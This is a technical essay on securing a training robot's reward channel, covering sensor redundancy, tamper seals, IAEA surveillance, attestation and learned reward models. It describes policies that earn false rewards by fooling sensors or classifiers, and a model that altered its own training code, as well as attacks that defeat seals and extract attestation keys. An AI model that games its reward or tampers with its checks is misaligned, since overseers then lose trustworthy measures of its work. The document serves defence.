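All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of false sensors, and they hold only if that assumption is correct. Suppose each of the five range finders gives a false reading in 1% of episodes, independently of the others. At least three will be false together in about one episode in 100,000. Now suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains what engineers call a common cause, an event that misleads all five, such as steam under the platform. Three or more false readings are then about a hundred times as likely, and reducing the range finders' independent errors would hardly change that.

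The failure of two sensors from the same cause contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 into the sea off Perpignan, France, in November 2008, which killed all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air. French accident investigators found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water before repainting it, without protecting the sensors. The water froze in flight and locked two of the three at almost the same angle. When the pilots tested the automatic protection against flying too slowly, which relied on these sensors, it did not act. Three sensors are enough to correct one false reading, but here two false readings agreed with each other and outnumbered the correct one.

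Combining different types of sensor prevents some faults from affecting all of them at once. Ice that locks a vane, for example, won't affect a satellite receiver. But a camera and a lidar both look at the same obstacle, so a change to the obstacle can affect both. *SecureNN*, a research presentation on attacks against self-driving cars, lists a study of physical attacks on systems that combine these two sensors, titled *Invisible for both Camera & LiDAR*.

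Combined sensors can also fail without a common cause if the software blends their readings without checking whether they agree. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a self-driving system that estimated its position from several sensors. The attack used only false satellite signals and had average success rates above 80% for both of its goals. *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025) adds that drifting calibration can make a system misinterpret its combined readings even when each sensor works correctly. For the warehouse, this is a reason not to mount two cameras on the same bracket, where one knock would change the aim of both.

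Dash and colleagues assume that an attacker corrupts only one sensor at a time, because it is hard to interfere with several sensors on a moving vehicle at once. This is reasonable for an outsider with a radio transmitter, but a robot arm can affect all the sensors at once by moving the object they measure. For example, lifting a parcel in front of the shelf changes the picture in every camera that faces the shelf.

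Training makes the problem worse. When the reward requires several sensors to agree, training does not reinforce an action that fools only one of them, but an action that fools them all still earns the full reward. If the robot's own movements can cause the one-in-1,000 event, that event may become more common as training goes on. An outside attacker usually needs more equipment and more work to fool more sensors, but ten cameras may be no harder for the robot to mislead than one.

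It therefore helps to count how many sensors each action could mislead, as well as how many are installed. The table below does this for three sensors at the parcel shelf. "Yes" means the sensor would register a newly shelved parcel even though the robot has not finished the task.

| Event | Ceiling camera | Side camera | Scale under the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ceiling camera turns towards a full bay | Yes | No | No |
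| The gripper holds a parcel just above the shelf | Yes | Yes | No |
| The empty gripper presses down on the shelf | No | No | Yes |
| The gripper rests a parcel on the shelf without letting go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A supervisor puts a parcel on the shelf during the episode | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A majority vote would issue a false reward in three of these five cases. Requiring all three instruments to agree would reduce that to two. The designer can deal with the held parcel by taking readings only after the arm has moved away. For the supervisor's parcel, the designer can check the load on the robot's joints, which would show that the arm had not set anything down. Quinonez and colleagues say their own method needs at least one combination of sensor and motor that still reveals the false reading, and the same requirement applies here. Extra cameras don't help to meet it, since a third one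 facing the shelf would only strengthen the false majority when the gripper holds up a parcel.

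## Sealing the equipment and inspecting the seals

Readings from the two cameras, the scale and the joint sensors at the parcel shelf can be checked against one another only while the equipment stays as the designer installed it. Over a month of training, someone may bump a bracket out of place, a technician may swap a cable, or a shift manager may open a camera housing, and the readings may not show it. Security engineers try to make such interference difficult and ensure it leaves a mark. Much of their experience comes from seals on cargo, medicines and nuclear material.

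### Resistance, detection, response and evidence

Protection against tampering can take four forms: resistance, detection, response and evidence. A steel housing resists tampering by making the camera hard to reach. A tilt switch detects it as soon as the camera moves, and a computer can respond by stopping the recording of rewards. A numbered seal across the housing's screws provides lasting evidence that someone can find later. A device that provides one form of protection doesn't always provide the others. A thick housing may resist an attack for an hour and look untouched afterwards, while a paper seal can show that someone opened the housing but can't keep them out.

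In *A Systems Approach to Tamper Protection*, Myre and Eaton discuss equipment that nuclear inspectors leave unattended for long periods. They note that some military enclosures detect an intruder and respond immediately to stop the intruder from using the contents. Such systems are usually complex and expensive, and nuclear inspectors have made little use of them.

Johnston and Warner, in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, advise that anyone who can't respond immediately doesn't need a real-time alarm. A nuclear inspector, for example, may be in another country when a switch trips. The parcel robot's operator can withhold doubtful rewards immediately, so alarms are useful there as well as seals.

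Myre and Eaton recommend combining alarms, such as tilt and cover switches, with passive seals and surfaces. They found the switches easy to read but more prone to false alarms than the passive measures, which take longer to examine. For example, a switch can sit behind a surface that nobody can restore once it is broken. Anyone trying to reach the switch has to break the surface, and removing the surface trips the switch.

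### Why the inspection matters

Johnston and Warner say that an intruder defeats a seal by opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without anyone noticing. Tearing the seal off does not defeat it, because the next inspector will see that it is missing. Whether a seal works therefore depends as much on the inspector as on the seal. The inspector has to know which seal belongs there, so every seal needs a serial number or some other unique mark.

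In their view, a seal is no better than its "use protocol", which covers how people buy, store, install, inspect, remove and dispose of it, how they protect the records, and how they train inspectors. A good seal on the warehouse camera gives little protection if the spares are kept in an open drawer.

Even experienced inspectors can miss simple tampering, which is a reason to give them a record of exactly what each seal should look like. At a 2006 symposium on security seals, 71 specialists in tamper detection examined packages, some of which a college student on Johnston and Warner's team had tampered with by simple means. The specialists did no better than random guessing. The test used product packaging, which differs from a seal on a camera.

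### Testing hundreds of seals

Roger Johnston and his colleagues tested seals for more than a decade, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory. Johnston and Garcia (1996) reported on 94 designs in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, after an initial assessment of 79. The designs ranged from adhesive tapes to metal cables and fibre-optic loops, and only three were electronic. The team defeated all of them with inexpensive tools that one person could carry. A well-practised person working alone needed between 3 seconds and 125 minutes per seal, averaging 4.3 minutes.

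A seal's price was a poor guide to its security. The linear correlation between price and the time needed to defeat a seal was 0.08, so price accounted for less than 1% of the variation in defeat times. On average, each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second to its defeat time.

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported much the same for a larger set of seals, and the expensive high-technology seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones. Johnston and Warner later gave figures for 244 designs, of which more than half were in critical use and 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

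| Study | Seal designs | Attacks demonstrated | Time to defeat | Price and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Garcia | 94 | 132 | Mean 4.3 minutes | Correlation 0.08 |
| Johnston and colleagues | 198 "additional" | 289 | Quick for every seal | Weak relation |
| Johnston and Warner | 244 | 393 | Mean 1.4 minutes, median 43 seconds | Correlation 0.10 |

The counts in the table shouldn't be added together. The first two sum to 292, more than the later total of 244, so the studies must have overlapped or counted designs differently. The fall in the average time also doesn't show that seals got worse, because the team had changed the set of seals and attacks and had probably become more skilled.

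The times also don't include preparation. Devising a successful attack took 2.3 hours on average, though half of the attacks took 12 minutes or less to devise. Johnston and Garcia warn that any assessment of this kind has serious limitations. One is that a particular expensive seal may be good even if the average correlation is low. Still, a buyer can't assume that a higher price brings more security.

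The team mainly advised making small, cheap changes to the seals and to how people use them. Installers and inspectors should learn the likely attacks, look for signs of them and get hands-on practice. According to the 2002 study, users almost never made even the simple changes. Los Alamos National Laboratory's press release *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) adds that defeating one seal doesn't mean a security programme has failed.

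Johnston and Warner also propose an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds secret information from the start and erases it when opened. If the inspector can't recover the secret, somebody has opened the seal. An ordinary seal acquires its evidence on opening, which gives the intruder a chance to hide it, whereas this seal leaves no damage to repair. They apply the same idea to alarms. An intruder could block a warning sent when something goes wrong, so the device regularly sends an "all OK" signal whose correct value only its owner knows, and the owner treats a missing signal as a warning. They acknowledge problems with battery life, false alarms and keeping the secret safe, and say such seals need more work than most users currently put in.

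### Cameras in somebody else's building

Nuclear safeguards are a demanding test of these ideas because the inspected party controls the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves cameras and seals in nuclear plants between visits. Myre and Eaton assume that an adversary there has plenty of time, can learn how the equipment is designed and has almost unlimited resources. A dishonest warehouse operator fits this description better than the robot does, though few operators would have a government's resources.

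The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes a camera with several layers of protection. Its housing is a tamper-indicating enclosure, which shows signs of any attempt to get in. Inside, a secure core protects the light sensor, critical electronics and cryptographic secrets, and an active mechanism detects interference with the core. Electronics close to the sensor sign each image so an inspector can later check which camera produced it and whether anyone has altered it. The next section explains signing and the risk of stolen keys. Long-life batteries keep the camera running for extended periods without outside power. The camera takes still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, to save the batteries and make review easier.

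A seal on the lid can't reveal a hole drilled through the side, so the walls need protection too. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes the case of the DCM-C5, one of the camera models in use. The case is made of anodised aluminium, whose oxide surface looks different from the metal underneath, so a cut should be visible. Optical fibres also run through the walls, and cutting one interrupts the light inside it.

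The plant's owner can switch off the power. In an older two-camera system that Myre and Eaton describe, a battery therefore keeps the tamper protection working during a power cut, and the equipment records how often and for how long the power fails. A circuit distinguishes a missing video signal from a cloth over the lens. Labels inside the housing record excessive heat and humidity, because someone could otherwise damage a camera and blame a poor component. Myre and Eaton also want the inspector to recognise failures easily, without making them obvious to the person diverting material.

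In 2023, the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, verified 26,000 seals and spent 14,302 days in the field. In 2024, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. During these visits, inspectors examine the equipment and compare its records with the plant's declarations. For many years they also had to take the standard metal seals back to headquarters, where staff compared the markings inside each seal with a record made before the seal was used.

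The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that a new passive seal, which inspectors can check on site, is gradually replacing the metal seal. It also reports that the agency's field systems, including digital cameras and electronic seals, were available more than 99.9% of the time. That figure reflects how rarely the equipment failed and doesn't measure how often it would catch a determined cheat. Inspectors spend so much time reviewing the cameras' pictures that the agency has begun using deep learning to help, which is authorised at seven facilities in Canada.

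### An intact camera with a misleading view

None of these layers protects the space in front of the lens. If someone puts a photograph of the scene there, an undamaged camera will produce a correctly signed picture of the photograph. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, 2014) calls this "before the lens" tampering.

Sandia National Laboratories designed cameras for places with dangerous levels of radiation. The design keeps the camera outside the room and uses mirrors to carry the image to it through a pipe. The longer light path gives an intruder more places to insert a false picture, and signing the camera's output can't reveal the false picture because it is inserted before the light reaches the camera.

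One remedy is to add a controlled light signal where the image enters the pipe and check that it reaches the camera. Baldwin, Sweatt and Thomas explain in *Standoff Video Surveillance for High Radiation Applications* that this would show that the pipe was intact, but would make the system no more secure than an ordinary camera. The signal has to come from the scene itself to guard against someone placing a photograph in front of the entrance. A clock in view would provide a changing signal, but Baldwin and colleagues point out that its owner can set it to any time. Several cameras in view of one another would help to some extent.

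Their preferred method, which they call dynamic optical watermarking, is to shine spots of light into the scene. The inspector's equipment varies the spots' colour, brightness, timing, number, size and position in ways that nobody in the plant can predict. Software then compares successive pictures to check that the expected changes appear. The method resembles the secret signal in motor commands described in the section on challenge tests, but it suits a fixed camera much better because the signal goes into the scene and nothing has to move.

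Baldwin and colleagues built a version on a laboratory bench. They fitted a DCM-C5 with a different lens, placed mirrors about two metres away and pointed the system at a toolbox. Light-emitting diodes near the camera sent light down a separate tube and onto the toolbox. A blue spot was visible to the naked eye even in a brightly lit room. Slides from their 2014 talk show that the spot stands out when a picture without it is subtracted from a picture with it. Software could therefore detect a spot too faint for people to notice.

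They had not yet automated the comparison, synchronised the light with the camera or developed a way to vary the number and position of the spots. The companion paper describes a test rig with two identical light paths and a switch between them, for comparing a genuine view with a substitute. It also describes a planned field demonstration. The bench results show that a camera can pick up the signal at this distance, but they don't include a detection rate for false scenes or a false alarm rate.

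The method would need some changes for the parcel shelf. Sandia's design packages the lamp with the camera, which is convenient in a nuclear plant because nothing has to go into the room separately. In the warehouse, if an elbow turned the whole package towards the neighbouring full bay, the spots would land there and still appear in the picture. A lamp fixed to the building and aimed at the correct shelf would avoid this.

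A photograph close to the lens might also catch some of the light. Baldwin and colleagues suggest using shadows and reflective surfaces to make the expected response more complex, which should make it harder for a flat picture to imitate. But a real parcel held up in the gripper would still pass.

### Sealing the parcel robot's equipment

The most useful seal on the warehouse camera would cross the joint between the camera and its bracket, where even a small turn of the camera would break it. The joint between the bracket and the post or ceiling also needs a seal, since a robot arm can push the whole assembly without breaking the first one. Other seals belong on the lens housing, the cable connectors, the scale and the cabinet that holds the evaluator's computer.

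The seal studies probably overstate how easily a robot could defeat a seal without being detected. A person who defeats a seal has to restore its appearance or replace it, and some of the Los Alamos attacks took the manual skill of an artist or artisan. A robot running an ordinary policy has no spare seals and no reason to repair a broken one, so a cheap seal that would delay a person for less than a minute could still give reliable evidence that the arm had moved the camera. The studies apply fully to the shift manager and the technician.

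However, as with alarms, the policy can still earn false reward in other ways if we throw out the episodes that end with a broken seal. For example, it can hold a parcel in front of the lens. Seals protect the equipment but not the scene in front of it, so they can't replace the second measurement or the projected light.

Smartt and Gastelum warn that normal operation in industrial settings may scratch or break tamper-indicating surfaces. A seal beside the arm's daily path could break so often that people stop taking it seriously. A tilt sensor on the bracket may work better there, with a passive seal on the far side that an inspector can check when the sensor detects movement.

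The inspector should be someone whose pay doesn't depend on the robot's success rate and who doesn't also calibrate the camera. The inspector needs the serial numbers, close-up photographs of the seals from the day of installation and a reference picture of the camera's normal view. The shift manager should not be able to change any of these. It would also help the inspector to practice on seals deliberately opened and reclosed, given how the 71 specialists performed.

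### Rewards since the last clean inspection

How often to inspect depends on how much training the operator is willing to lose. Suppose the robot attempts one parcel a minute during an eight-hour shift. If an inspection finds a broken seal, up to 480 episodes are in doubt when inspections are daily, and up to 2,400 when they are five shifts apart. The robot in *A Walk in the Park* learned to walk in 20 minutes and would collect 576,000 rewards in a shift, so a daily inspection would come far too late. Robots that learn this quickly also need electronic tamper detection.

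A broken passive seal doesn't show when it broke, so every reward since the last clean inspection is in doubt. An electronic seal can narrow that period. One that the IAEA has used sends pulses of light round a fibre-optic loop and records the time and duration of each opening. If the log is sound and shows a single opening at two in the afternoon, the operator has good reason to keep the morning's rewards.

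Some inspections will be inconclusive, for example when a seal has a scratch that could have come from a passing trolley. Myre and Eaton say that an inspector who can't rule out tampering should gather more information, which may settle the question immediately or later. The operator could compare the doubtful episodes with the customer's parcel count, or with recordings from a camera whose seals are intact.

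An inspector can lose track of equipment and material, as the IAEA recently did in Iran. In a letter of 29 January 2026, the IAEA told Iran that without declarations, reports and access it would not be able to conclude that nobody had diverted declared nuclear material. The following month, it stopped all field verification there because of the military conflict, and it had resumed only some by June. The IAEA did not say in its letter that anyone had diverted material. Similarly, rewards from a period without a valid inspection are unverified rather than false, and the operator should not relabel them as failures, because that would punish the robot for parcels it may have shelved.

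The safest course is to keep new episodes out of training until the next clean inspection. With daily inspections, the policy would learn from each day's work a day late. If that is too slow, the operator can train on the rewards immediately but save a copy of the policy, the replay buffer and any other learned components at every clean inspection. If a later inspection finds a broken seal, the operator has to go back to the last saved copy and train again from there, because deleting the doubtful episodes won't undo what the policy has learned from them.

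## Verifying the software and signing the readings

A seal on the evaluator's cabinet can show that somebody opened it, but a shift manager with a password could lower the classifier's threshold over the network without touching the cabinet. A faulty update could also lower it. The operator can't rely on the version number the computer reports to detect such changes, because altered software can report a false one. Cryptographic checks are more reliable, and the same tools can protect readings after they leave the sensor.

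### Hashes, signatures and protected keys

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Comparing the hashes of two programs is therefore as good as comparing the programs themselves.

Anyone can copy a hash, so it doesn't show which device produced it. A digital signature identifies the device, which computes it from a message and a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A message authentication code takes less computation and uses the same secret key at both ends. HMAC, the usual kind, mixes the key into a hash. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, so the shift manager must not have access to the checking computer's copy of the key either.

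Both methods fail if the software under examination can read the key. Many small controllers prevent this with Arm's TrustZone-M, a hardware feature that divides the processor into a "secure world" and a "non-secure world". The key and a small trusted program go in the secure world. The operating system and ordinary applications run in the non-secure world and can't read the key, even if an attacker controls them completely.

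### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation is a device's signed statement about the software it runs, which another party checks. RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), gives the standard names for the roles. The device being checked is the Attester, and its report about itself is Evidence. A Verifier checks the Evidence against a policy and passes the result to a Relying Party, which decides whether to trust the device. For example, a bank's system might refuse to deal with another system that is not known to be in a good state.

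In the warehouse, the Attester would be the evaluator's computer and the Verifier a machine that only the designer controls. The Relying Party would be the program that adds rewards to the replay buffer. A check has five steps:

1. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, the challenge.
2. The trusted program on the evaluator's computer hashes the software in memory. This hash is the measurement.
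3. It signs the measurement together with the challenge and returns both as Evidence.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurement with its reference values, the hashes of approved versions.
5. The replay buffer's program receives the result and accepts or holds back the rewards.

Without the challenge, the computer could return an answer recorded before somebody altered the software. According to a draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, the Verifier also needs trusted reference values and endorsements, such as a manufacturer's statement that a key belongs to a genuine device. Whoever supplies the reference values can approve a bad classifier, much as a dishonest workshop could miscalibrate a tachograph.

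The measurement has to cover everything that can change the reward. For a learned evaluator, this includes the program, the network's trained weights, the success threshold and the cropping settings. If the threshold is in a settings file that the measurement omits, the manager can lower the threshold and the check will still pass. Retraining the classifier changes its hash, so someone has to approve a new reference value each time.

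An ordinary policy can't access this software, so attestation mainly guards against people and faulty updates. Anthropic's researchers saw a model alter its own training code, so attestation matters more for a robot whose language model can edit files. The reference values must then be stored where the model can't change them.

### Changes between checks

Suppose the Verifier checks the evaluator every hour. Someone could lower the threshold at five past and restore it at five to, and both checks would pass. At one parcel a minute, the replay buffer would take in 50 doubtful episodes. Frolikov, Prapty and Kim (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks*, describe malware that exploits this gap by erasing itself and restoring the original software before the next check. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".)

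They build on two earlier designs for small controllers, RATA and CASU. RATA uses hardware to record when the program memory last changed, in a place no software can write to. CASU allows only authenticated updates to program memory and resets the device if anything else tries to change it. CASU gives stronger protection, but RATA's record would help an operator decide which rewards to set aside. The record holds only the latest change, so if somebody lowers the threshold and later restores it, everything between the last clean check and the restoration is in doubt. Either design would protect the threshold only if it were stored in program memory.

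RATA also saves time, because each check covers a 32-byte record instead of the whole program. Frolikov and colleagues cite a small controller that takes about 450 milliseconds to compute an HMAC over 4 kilobytes, long enough for the robot in *A Walk in the Park* to choose nine actions.

When several devices are checked one after another, somebody could also alter the camera's controller after it passes but before the scale's controller is checked. The Verifier would still accept both as sound. The method of Frolikov and colleagues leaves less time for such tampering by making all the devices start their checks at almost the same moment.

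### Checking without stopping the robot

Older attestation methods stop all other tasks while they hash the memory, because malware could otherwise avoid detection by moving from a part not yet hashed to one already hashed. A half-second pause might be harmless in a thermometer, but it could make a walking robot fall.

An earlier method called SMARM divides the memory into n blocks, hashes them in a secret random order, and lets other tasks run between blocks. Malware can still move after each block, but it has to guess where to go. Its chance of being in the next block is about 1/n, so its chance of escaping all n is roughly

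(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 37%

for large n. Seven passes reduce this to less than 0.1%.

Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *SMARM+*, measured how this affects a real-time task. They ran one task 10, 100 or 1,000 times a second during attestation on a 110-megahertz controller with TrustZone-M. The task kept close to its normal rate with blocks of up to 1,024 bytes. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, it fell to about 27% of that rate on one operating system and 32% on another.

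Smaller blocks increase the secure memory needed to store the secret order, to about 13 kilobytes for 64-byte blocks. One of the researchers' variants cut that to 1 kilobyte but lengthened each pass from 0.64 seconds to 9.3. Blocks of 1,024 bytes look like a reasonable compromise. At that size, the original method took about half a second per pass, so seven passes would take about three and a half seconds. A robot's controller usually runs many tasks at once and might have less spare capacity than the test system, which ran only one.

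### Proving that the approved code ran

Attestation can show that the approved program is in memory, but other software on the same controller may still have written the reported reading. A proof of execution solves this problem by tying an output to a particular run of a particular function. Earlier versions allowed no interruptions during that run, so they can't be used on a controller that must handle urgent tasks.

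*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) removed that restriction with a design called PEARTS. Let F be the function whose execution must be proved, such as one that reads the scale under the shelf. When a challenge arrives, the trusted program hashes F, places its code and data in a protected region of memory, and starts it. If another task needs the processor, the trusted program closes the region, notes the time and hands over control. Later it reopens the region and resumes F at the instruction where it stopped.

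Another task may try to change F's memory or the settings of its sensor in the meantime. The trusted program then records the attempt and lets it go ahead, since blocking it could hold up something urgent. When F finishes, the trusted program signs everything together:

σ = Sign(H(F) ‖ challenge ‖ interference log ‖ timing log ‖ output)

Here H(F) is the hash of F, and ‖ means concatenation. The Verifier normally accepts the output only if the signature is valid, the interference log is empty and every pause was acceptably short. Pauses matter because delay alone can corrupt a reading. For example, an ultrasonic range finder calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so a badly timed interruption could change the result without altering any memory.

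Recording interference without preventing it suits a reward channel, since the robot can carry on working while the operator discards the doubtful reading.

Joia Neto and colleagues tested PEARTS with eight programs on a controller running FreeRTOS, a common real-time operating system, which they did not have to modify. The proven function took 10.6% to 19.8% longer with one task and up to 26.8% longer with eight. Another task running alongside it took 10.5% to 16.1% longer, depending on how often interrupts occurred. Each interruption delayed the start of the urgent code by about a microsecond. A designer could probably fit these delays into a control loop, but would have to allow time for them from the beginning.

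The proof doesn't cover bugs in F, physical attacks on the chip or false signals reaching the sensor. A compromised operating system can also stop F from running, in which case no proof arrives. The design is for small controllers with perhaps dozens of kilobytes of memory, which is enough to read a scale but not to run a typical image classifier.

### Recording the path through the program

An attacker who finds a bug in approved code can sometimes make the program run its own instructions in the wrong order. The hash remains correct because the code in memory hasn't changed. To detect such attacks, control-flow attestation logs each jump the program makes and sends the log to the Verifier, which looks for paths the program should never take.

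Compromised software might not send the log. A stricter version, control-flow auditing, therefore pauses the program until the Verifier confirms receipt. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) reduced the waiting by dividing the log in two, so that the program fills one half while separate hardware sends the other.

They tried this on four programs, including the motor control of a small tracked rover, with a simulated round-trip network delay of 100 milliseconds. They compared the programs' running times with those under a method that doesn't guarantee delivery.

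| Design | Log size | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier auditing design | 2 KB | 48.9–70.9% |
| Divided log | 2 KB | 24.8–41.3% |
| Divided log | 4 KB | 15.5–22.6% |

If both halves fill up before the Verifier replies, the program still has to stop, so a network failure could halt whatever the controller is running. The method therefore belongs on a measuring device, not on the controller that keeps a robot upright. It also needed custom hardware, which Lengert and colleagues built on a reconfigurable chip.

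A log of jumps doesn't record the values the program used. If somebody lowers the classifier's threshold, the program takes its normal path for "parcel present", only more often. Detecting this change still requires attestation of the settings.

### Altered, missing and replayed readings

Once a device has produced a reading, it can attach a tag that makes later changes visible:

tag = HMAC_k(device ‖ counter ‖ time ‖ reading)

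The counter rises by one with every reading and never goes down. Both the counter and the clock have to be in the protected part of the device, or other software could reset them.

| Event | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes a stored reading | The tag no longer matches |
| Somebody deletes a failed episode | A number is missing from the sequence |
| Somebody sends an old reading again | The counter repeats and the time is old |
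| The device stops sending | The next number does not arrive when due |
| A loose connector freezes the picture before the camera tags it | Nothing wrong: the counter, time and tag are all valid |

Deleting the most recent readings leaves no gap in the sequence, so messages have to be due at regular times for the checker to detect that some are missing. Johnston and Warner's "all OK" signal uses the same idea. A tag protects a reading only from changes made after the tag is attached, so the frozen picture is a reason to attach it as close to the sensor as possible, as the IAEA's cameras do.

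Household electricity meters have a similar problem, since the customer has both a motive to under-report and the meter on the wall. Shakiba, Ghaeini and Dorri Nogoorani (2026), in *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees*, designed a check that the electricity company runs before accepting a meter's scheduled data. It covers the meter's identity, settings, software version and similar records. The trusted part of the meter hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For two records a and b:

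root = H(H(a) ‖ H(b))

This structure is a Merkle tree, in which any change to a record changes the root. An auditor can check one record among 1,024 by recomputing the ten hashes above it, which would help in a dispute over a single parcel.

The company's server sends a random number N with the time and an HMAC. The meter rejects a request with an old or repeated time, and otherwise replies with

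HMAC_K(root ‖ N)

The server has the expected root, so it can calculate the same value as the meter and compare the two. If a meter fails the check, the server tries again, then blocks the meter, and the company eventually sends someone to inspect it.

In tests, the whole process took 3.9 seconds with 128 records and 27.1 seconds with 1,024. Moving data in and out of secure storage took 21.2 of those 27.1 seconds, so faster storage would help more than faster hashing. Shakiba and colleagues ran the tests in a virtual machine on a PC, so a real meter's times could be quite different. Still, checks that take seconds are better suited to batches of records than to the individual rewards of a walking robot, which receives 20 a second.

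The meter design uses HMAC because public-key signatures need more computing power and memory, but the company's server then holds a copy of every meter's key. This may be acceptable for an electricity company, but if the warehouse operator runs the server, the operator could use the keys to produce valid readings for parcels that never reached the shelf. Public-key signatures are worth the extra computing power and memory where the operator might falsify readings.

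### Valid signatures on false inputs

*An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could open a door after recognising a person's face or another physical feature. The sensor signs a confirmation that it has detected a match. The researchers assume that secure hardware protects the signing key and that attestation reveals altered code. They must also assume that the sensor can detect spoofed readings, because it would otherwise sign a match for a good enough mask.

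Some cameras attach signed credentials to their photographs. These can show which camera took a picture and whether anyone has edited it since but, like the signatures on the IAEA's pictures, not whether the scene in front of the lens was genuine.

This gap matters more for a learning robot than for most human attackers, because an ordinary policy can't forge a signature or rewrite the evaluator, and anything it does to the camera or the scene happens before the camera signs the reading. Errors the evaluator makes without any tampering, which the next section covers, are also correctly signed. An operator could therefore see every attestation check pass while the robot keeps earning false rewards.

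### Keys taken from server processors

A learned evaluator often runs on a server, where Intel and AMD processors offer protected areas known as trusted execution environments. These are designed to stop even the server's owner from seeing inside them or faking their attestation. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this protection, all using a device fitted between the processor and its memory. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, applied to its third-generation Xeon processors with older DDR4 memory.

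The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), works on the newer DDR5 memory. The researchers report extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign a report for software running with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia graphics processor's attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered a signing key from encryption software inside a protected virtual machine, even with AMD's latest countermeasure switched on.

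The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack takes three minutes according to a report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum.

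Intel replied that its product is still not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to The Hacker News, AMD took the same position and said it planned no fix. The Hacker News also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these environments should withstand. The manufacturers assume a data centre whose operator keeps intruders out, but many customers use the technology because they don't want to trust the operator. A designer who trusts the warehouse's managers can reasonably rely on a locked server room. But if a customer pays according to attested success rates, the managers have a motive to cheat and can get into the room.

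Some services have responded by checking where a server is, or by accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. The warehouse could combine such a list with a sealed cabinet.

The findings don't carry over directly to the small controllers described above, which have their working memory on the same chip as the processor and so have no memory slot for such a device. That doesn't make them safe from physical attacks, which the work on PEARTS, control-flow auditing, SMARM+ and synchronised checks explicitly excludes. Shakiba and colleagues say the trusted environment protects their meter from physical tampering, but they did not test this. A robot with a larger on-board computer and separate memory chips may be more exposed, depending on how that computer encrypts its memory.

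The concern is with people, because the robot's arm is not going to carry out an attack like this. A stolen key remains useful after the thief has removed their equipment and closed the cabinet. If an inspector finds a broken seal on the server, running attestation again proves little, because someone with the key could fake a pass. The operator should take that processor off the approved list and treat the rewards since the last clean inspection as unverified.

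## Judging success from camera images

An evaluator can run approved software on a genuine, correctly signed picture and still report that an empty shelf holds a parcel. The picture may not show the detail that matters, or the evaluator may have learned the wrong pattern from its training pictures. A policy that exploits such an error is gaming the measure rather than tampering with the channel.

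### From video and instruction to a score

The evaluators in *PAKT* and *WoVR+* are classifiers for particular tasks. Newer evaluators also take a written instruction, so one model can score many tasks. Researchers build most of these by taking a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and images, and training it further on robot videos.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models of this kind. Each scores a video of a whole episode against its instruction, from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (the final state meets every requirement). Most recordings of robots are successful demonstrations, which show little about what failure looks like. The researchers therefore turned some successes into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with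 an instruction to put it on a shelf. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on their benchmark rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

Robometer, a model from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, gives a score at every frame. Its training data include more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For a successful demonstration with T frames, the model learns to output this progress value at frame t:

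p_t = t / T

It also learns to output a probability of success, with a target of 1 for the last frame and 0 for every earlier frame. Failed attempts are harder to label because the robot may get close and then undo its work. The researchers therefore pair failures with successes at the same task and train the model to pick the better one. Other pairs include a demonstration played partly backwards or a video of a different task.

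### Policies that exploited their classifiers

False successes were a problem before these models existed. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted to let users specify a task with examples of the finished result. A classifier trained to separate those examples from failures can be an unreliable source of reward, because nobody can collect examples of every possible failure. Training the policy can push it towards states unlike any the classifier has seen, where a high score may not indicate success.

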